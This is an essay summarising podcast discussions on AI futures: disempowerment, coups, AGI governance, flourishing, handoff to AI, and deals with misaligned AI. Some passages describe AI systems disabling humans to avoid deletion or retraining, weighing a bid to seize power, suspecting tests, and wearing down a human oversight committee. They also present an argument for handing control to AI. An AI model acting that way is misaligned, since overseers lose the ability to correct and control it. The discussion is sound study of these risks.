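Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who each appeared on the show in September 2025, worry that people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. In *gradual disempowerment*, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so a government that can get its revenue from AI companies needs its citizens less. Davidson and colleagues make the same point by comparing such governments to those of countries rich in natural resources, which are often less accountable.

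Duvenaud described the politics that might follow in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. If people's only income is a universal payment from the state, the way to get richer is to persuade the government to pay their group more. Many would become full-time activists and feel they had no choice. The resources that keep ordinary humans alive could instead support perhaps millions of simulated beings who seemed more sympathetic, so keeping the humans alive might start to look irresponsible. Savings might not protect people either, because property rights could erode, as he discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*.

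Voters might see this coming and stop it while their votes still counted, because the process is slow and much of it would happen in public. But each step can benefit whoever takes it. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that bans automation may fall behind its neighbours. Voters would have to give up these gains to prevent the harm, even though no single step causes it.

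Phil Trammell's March 2026 episode covered what could happen to wealth. Today, new machines often make workers more productive, which raises their wages. According to Forethought's notes, Trammell argued that full automation would make capital and labour "gross substitutes". As machines accumulated, a growing share of income would then go to the people who own them. He thinks the economist Thomas Piketty was probably wrong about runaway inequality in the past but right about the future, when inheritance would matter far more.

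The safeguards against coups would do little about this. Ordinary people could steadily lose their bargaining power even if every AI system obeyed the law and every robot army had several commanders. That loss could also make a coup easier. In a summary of Hadshar's interview with 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi writes that Hadshar's central concern is how these processes reinforce each other, since people who have lost their economic power are less able to resist.

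On 12 December 2025, Hadshar and Nora Ammann, who works at the British research agency ARIA, discussed whether "checks and balances" is a better way to think about the problem than "power concentration". Concentrated power is sometimes useful, as in an emergency, provided that somebody can still take it away. And power can remain spread across many companies and agencies while the public loses any means of stopping them. Asking who can stop whom covers both the coup and the slow decline, so it seems the better question. But it is hard to answer because, as the two discussed, it is difficult to know where power lies. A parliament, for example, may keep all its formal powers but lack the expertise to use them.

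### A satellite company as a model

Hadshar's proposal for sharing power between countries starts from Intelsat, the subject of the first full *ForeCast* interview. The United States and a group of mostly allied countries founded this consortium in 1964 to build a worldwide network of communications satellites. Members' votes depended on how much they had invested. The American member, the company Comsat, began with about 61% of the votes, but permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 limited any one member to 40%. The United States still had the most votes, and its partners shared in the decisions and profits.

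Hadshar returned to the idea on 27 January 2026. According to Forethought's notes, she discussed treating AGI as commercial infrastructure, like a satellite network, rather than as a weapon or a science project. She also discussed which voting rules might make a US-led coalition workable, and the chance that the first developer of AGI would become a de facto world government.

An Intelsat for AGI would make it harder for one president or company to claim all the benefits. Allied governments would have votes and, if the rules allowed, their own inspectors. But it would not stop a country outside the coalition from building AGI, and having votes on the board would not help allies detect a secret loyalty. It could also create a single project like the one that made Reeves's coup possible. Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising AI development unless other dangers make it necessary.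 If development is centralised, they want courts, legislators and ideally allied countries to oversee it, and several organisations to sell access to its AI. Davidson was somewhat more positive on AXRP, saying that a very well-designed central project could be safer than the current situation, though several regulated projects would probably be safer still.

The hardest problem is keeping the strongest member in the agreement. A seized communications satellite would have been of little use without ground stations in other countries, but AGI could be immensely useful to whoever controlled the data centers. The paper mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which gave Britain and Canada places on a joint committee overseeing nuclear weapons development. Three years later, Congress passed a law that cut both countries off from American nuclear secrets.

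## What would make the future good, beyond surviving?

Even if humanity avoided every coup and kept AI under control, the future could still be far worse than it might have been. MacAskill came on the show on 4 August 2025 to discuss the essays in which he argues that this shortfall may matter as much as extinction.

### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the expected value of the future as the product of two quantities. *Surviving* is the chance that humanity gets through this century without extinction or another catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless. *Flourishing* is how good the future would be on average if humanity survives, as a share of the best feasible future, which he defines as one that goes better than 99.99% of the ways things might go.

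He illustrates this with a survival chance of 80% and flourishing of 10%, which are close to his own views.

| | Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% | |
| Certain survival | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2 points |
| Full flourishing | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72 points |

The second gain is 36 times the first, the same ratio MacAskill gives. On these numbers, raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. If survival is 95% likely and flourishing is 5%, the ratio is 361.

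Flourishing offers the larger possible gain whenever the figure for survival is higher than the figure for flourishing. For somebody who thinks humanity has a 5% chance of surviving AI, but expects a future worth 80% of the best if it does, survival offers the larger gain. Certain survival would add 76 percentage points, and full flourishing would add only one.

The table also compares complete solutions, and nobody knows how to achieve either. A more realistic project might raise the chance of survival from 80% to 82%. To match it, a project on flourishing would have to raise flourishing from 10% to 10.25%. Although that increase is small, it is very hard to say what would produce it or how anyone could tell that it had worked. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, and because of it he puts the two kinds of work "in the same ballpark" rather than ranking flourishing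 first.

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value by comparing gambles, so a future is worth 10% of the best one if it is as good as a 10% chance of the best one and a 90% chance of extinction. They accept that this makes their view less intuitive, and add that a gamble can be better without anyone having the right to take it on other people's behalf. But many people would prefer a guaranteed pleasant future to a coin toss between the best future and extinction, which means they value the pleasant future at more than half of the best one. If flourishing is 50% rather than 10%, and survival is still 80%, the ratio falls from 36 to four.

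### Why a pleasant future might not be enough

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, with little animal suffering and no war. They think it could still miss most of the value that was possible. One reason is that a galaxy full of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable than one solar system of them.

Moral theories that agree today could also recommend very different futures. On the *total view* in population ethics, the best population has the largest sum of wellbeing, which might mean enormous numbers of modestly happy beings. On a *critical-level view*, a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold, so the same population could be worse than nothing. Similarly, people who think only pleasant experience matters might want to fill the universe with blissful minds that do nothing,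 while people who also value knowledge and friendship would think this a terrible waste.

Society could also go wrong in how it treats digital minds. If people own them as software, most of the beings in existence might have lives far worse than they could have been. If digital minds can vote, they might soon outnumber human voters and run everything, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance.

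MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating the value of a future as the product of many factors. A society that scored 80% on each of six factors would get only 26% of the possible value, and one that scored 5% on a single factor would get at most 5%, even if it scored 100% on the rest.

The argument about size persuades only people who think that creating extra happy beings makes the future better, and many don't. The argument about digital minds is harder to dismiss because it concerns the treatment of beings who will exist anyway. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future with only a tiny share of the best possible value need not be bleak for anyone. Its joy would be real, and there could be far more of it than there is today.

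### Could people reach it anyway?

A narrow target may still be a likely outcome if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill use this comparison to ask whether future people would aim at the good.

The two authors doubt that everybody will come to agree on the right values and act on them. They have more hope for partial agreement combined with trade. Suppose a minority wants distant galaxies to contain as much happiness as possible, while most people care about comfort close to home. The minority could trade its share of nearby resources for the galaxies, and both sides would get nearly everything they wanted. Threats could ruin this. Someone who knows that the minority hates suffering could threaten to create a great deal of it unless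 the minority meets their demands.

Trade might also fail if both sides want as much of the universe as possible and don't care when they get it, since any galaxy one side gains is one the other loses. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) answer that such rivals could still specialise, with one developing better rockets and the other better computers. Both would gain by expanding sooner, because distant galaxies slip out of reach with every year of delay. Both sides could therefore have more resources, but they might still not use them well, which was the original worry.

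All this would matter less if later generations could correct the mistakes. Until now they usually could, because rulers die, soldiers change sides and new inventions upset the existing order. MacAskill argues that AI could weaken these sources of change. A government of AI officials could preserve its founders' values exactly, and the first settlers of space could claim nearly all the resources anyone will ever have.

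Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote the standard analysis of such lock-in. Goldstein and Salib object that it assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed, and elections and separated powers are meant to prevent one. Their objection is a reason to study how one could arise, but it is less reassuring if a leading country could outgrow all the others.

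### Viatopia

Planning directly for the best future is unwise if nobody knows what it looks like. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming instead for a waystation he calls viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares this approach to that of a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but knows that a good education will help.

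He contrasts this with two other approaches. *Utopianism* means choosing a perfect society and building it, but past utopias usually look horrible to later generations. *Protopianism* means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill sees a lot of merit in protopianism but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. It can't settle, for instance, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom first.

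His provisional list of what a viatopia would need includes material abundance, very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war. It also includes keeping many futures open and arranging public debate so that better arguments tend to win. One version of viatopia is the *long reflection*, which he and Ord have promoted. In it, a safe and stable society takes time to work out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible.

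Most people would welcome everything on that list, but its weakness is that it doesn't settle the hard choices that arise when two items conflict. For example, if a society is so stable that nobody can overturn its good institutions, its bad ones may be hard to overturn too.

### The case for keeping markets and democracy

According to the episode notes in Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, Salib and Goldstein returned to the show on 31 July 2026 to defend what they call the "null hypothesis" that free markets and democratic government may already hold most of the answers for governing the far future.

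In their paper they compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who correctly identified some harmful trends in early industrial society but did not foresee that elections and redistribution would correct them. They then ask whether each of the standard arguments for liberal institutions would still hold with advanced AI. Most of the arguments for markets would. A powerful computer could process more information than any Soviet planner, but people often don't know what they want until they face real choices at real prices. In the episode they also discuss whether AI could get around this by reading people's preferences directly.

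Salib and Goldstein's most important argument for democracy is that it pushes leaders to provide things everybody can use, such as roads and research. A leader who needs half the voters can't afford to bribe each of them, so providing these things is cheaper, whereas a dictator who depends on a few generals can just pay them. Elections also let voters remove a bad government even if they don't know what a good policy would be. Salib and Goldstein concede that one traditional argument for democracy, that a large electorate pools knowledge, will weaken as other ways of predicting improve.

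The argument about leaders fails if AI lets a ruler do without human supporters, a danger the two guests discussed on the show. In the paper they reply that AI systems may have goals of their own, so a ruler would have to bargain with them too. That reply doesn't help if the AI is perfectly obedient. Their case for democracy therefore depends on the safeguards against AI-enabled coups working first.

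Goldstein and Salib also argue that markets can produce good results even if people never improve morally, because selfish traders still satisfy each other's preferences. But markets respond only to those with something to spend, and an animal or a digital mind that somebody owns has no money and no vote. Goldstein and Salib admit that lasting bad values would be more worrying for anyone who measures welfare by pleasure or friendship rather than by satisfied preferences.

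#### Would viatopia be illiberal?

Goldstein and Salib worry that viatopia sounds liberal in the abstract but might not be in practice. MacAskill's formal definition requires a society's expected value to be at least 50% of the value of the best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib imagine a choice between a liberal society certain to be worth 45% and a coup in which a small group with good morals ends democracy, with a 20% chance of reaching 50%. The coup is worth only 10% in expectation, but it is the only option that could produce a viatopia under the formal definition.

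MacAskill could give a good answer, because he and Moorhouse write in *Better Futures* that such thresholds aren't special, and that going from 10% to 20% is as valuable as going from 45% to 55%. By that measure the liberal plan is clearly better, so the example is more a problem for the definition than for the idea.

Their criticism of the long reflection is harder to answer. At 3% annual growth, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. A society that wanted to spend two centuries preparing for such a change would have to stop it from happening in the meantime, perhaps by banning AI development or the settlement of space. A defender could reply that only irreversible decisions have to wait, but someone would still need the power to decide which decisions are irreversible and to stop everyone who disagreed.

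### Handing the decisions to AI

Adelstein, who appeared on 4 September 2026, favours *handoff*, giving the most important decisions about the future to AI systems. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), published in June under the name of his blog, he argues that AI could become more virtuous and much more intelligent than people, and fast enough to deal with crises that leave humans no time to think. He wants the AI to reason about ethics and change its values when it finds good arguments, because he thinks that fixing today's values in place would be a disaster.

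His estimates explain why he is willing to take the risk. If handoff goes well and there are moral truths, he expects a world that follows them. If there are none, he expects a fair compromise between reasonable moral views, which he guesses would be worth less than a tenth as much. Without handoff, he expects an unguided world worth less than a tenth of the compromise, or under 1% of the best. His case for taking the risk depends almost entirely on these guesses. If an unguided world is worth 30% of the best, a failed handoff could destroy much more value.

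He sets six conditions. People should have strong evidence that the AI isn't secretly scheming. The AI should be good at philosophy, willing to revise its values, consistent in what it wants and far more intelligent than humans. It should also have a record of making good decisions when less is at stake, such as running a company.

The obvious objection is that humans would lose control of their future. Adelstein replies that representative democracy is already a kind of handoff, and that the present course may exclude a far larger number of digital minds from power. Humans could also keep the nearby region of space and run it as they liked. The comparison with democracy is weak, because voters can dismiss their representatives. According to Forethought's notes, he and Moorhouse discussed whether humans should be able to take back control or "tie ourselves to the mast".

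Even a formal right to take back control from AIs might give humans little real control. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a human committee that oversees an army of superintelligent systems. Whenever the committee objects, the AIs patiently explain why the committee is wrong, and eventually its members stop objecting.

Salib and Goldstein prefer to give votes to AI systems that have values of their own. This overlaps with Adelstein's position, since one of his routes to handoff is to grant digital minds political rights and let their numbers grow. But Salib and Goldstein would consider limiting AI's total share of the vote, or how fast AI systems can reproduce, because otherwise whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters.

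### Can AI become wise?

Handoff makes sense only if AI gets good at philosophy, and it may not. Developers can reward AI for correct answers in maths and coding because a computer can check a proof or run a program, but nobody can check an answer in ethics that way. According to Forethought, Wei Dai discussed in his mid-2026 episode whether AI's wisdom will inevitably lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, maths and science. The conversation also covered *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, and whether people must understand it before they can trust AI with questions about the long-run future.

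Dai and Moorhouse also discussed "illegible problems", which are extremely important but almost nobody has noticed. These are especially dangerous in a race, because a company may delay a product to fix an obvious fault but has no reason to delay it for one that nobody has described.

Adelstein takes up the difficulty in a companion essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, written as Bentham's Bulldog. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. One of his proposals is for human philosophers to grade the first AI systems, since people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. Each generation of AI would then grade a slightly better one. Another plan, from Carl Shulman, is to train many AI systems to reason in different ways, see which do best on questions with checkable answers, and trust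 those systems on the rest.

Both plans could fail without anybody noticing. An AI that starts from bad moral intuitions may become more consistent at each step of the ladder without getting closer to the truth, and the methods that work in physics may not work in ethics. Adelstein admits both points but replies that AI would probably still make better decisions than people. Yet he also thinks that an AI only somewhat better than the best human philosophers would miss most of the future's value, so handoff to such an AI would bring a smaller gain and many of the same dangers.

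### Making peace pay

People may also have to live alongside AI systems whose values they don't share. Salib and Goldstein's first episode, on 9 July 2025, was about giving such systems legal rights as a way of protecting humans.

Suppose humans can delete or retrain an AI whenever they like, and the AI might be able to disable them first. The payoffs below are made up. Each pair lists the humans' payoff first and the AI's second.

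| Humans | AI | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | Peace | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| Attack | Peace | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Peace | Attack | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Attack | Attack | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a payoff of 1. If the AI can own property and enforce contracts, the two sides can do business for years, which raises the payoff from peace to 5 each, and neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Rights don't remove the danger entirely, because a side that expects an attack should still strike first.

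The payoffs could also change as AI improves. If an AI could easily win and take everything, attacking might be worth 8 to it, more than the 5 it gets from trade, so trade would no longer keep the peace. Human labour might still have some value to a far more capable AI, because the AI could better spend its time on other things. But Goldstein and Salib acknowledge in *Liberalism Forever* that human wages would suffer if AI needed the same scarce resources that keep people alive. An AI in that position would also have more reason to take those resources than to trade for them.

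Finnveden's episode of 19 December 2025 was about offering deals to misaligned AI systems. For example, an AI might think it has a 5% chance of seizing power and expect its developers to retrain it if it fails. A reliable promise of something it values more than that chance could persuade it to reveal its goals and work honestly instead of trying to seize power. If the AI wants only a modest amount of resources, a very small offer could be enough.

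The AI must believe the promise, however, and it may suspect a test, because developers regularly place AI systems in fictional situations. It also can't sue if the company breaks its word, so property and contract rights would make these deals more credible. Developers would also have to avoid rewarding well-behaved systems for pretending to be dangerous.

### Competition, better tools and money

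Joe Carlsmith's episode of 28 November 2025 was about consciousness and competition. A company chooses the AI that does the job best, whether or not it feels anything. If conscious minds turned out to be slower or more expensive, competition could fill the economy with systems that experience nothing, even though no one chose that outcome. Goldstein and Salib cite a talk in which Carlsmith argues that a good future needs at least some power in the hands of agents who are trying to make things good. They disagree because they think markets promote welfare even when people are selfish. Consciousness is a difficult case for their view, because a market could run efficiently without any conscious beings to benefit from it.

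Other guests would start by improving human judgement. Lizka Vaintrob discussed AI tools for reducing existential risk in April 2025, and a year later Owen Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar discussed tools for reasoning and coordination. According to Forethought's notes, these include systems that track how reliable a source has been and automated arms inspections that confirm a country is obeying a treaty without revealing its secrets. Such inspections could let governments that don't trust each other make agreements. The same technology could also help companies fix prices or conspirators coordinate, and the two guests discussed whether cooperation or collusion is more likely. These tools are useful much sooner than handoff and easier to abandon if they fail. They can't help people who ignore good advice, though, and Adelstein expects most people to ignore moral advice they dislike.

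Davidson and MacAskill asked in July 2026 whether large donors should save their money for the intelligence explosion, and in October MacAskill and Mia Taylor discussed how philanthropy might lead to better futures. Saving looks attractive if investments grow quickly and AI makes research much cheaper. A fund that doubled every year would be eight times larger after three years. But if everyone else's wealth also grew eightfold, the donor's share of total wealth would stay the same, and that share matters when people compete for something scarce, such as political influence or territory in space. Donors who want to influence rules about space or the treatment of digital minds may therefore do more good by spending early, before other people have settled those questions.
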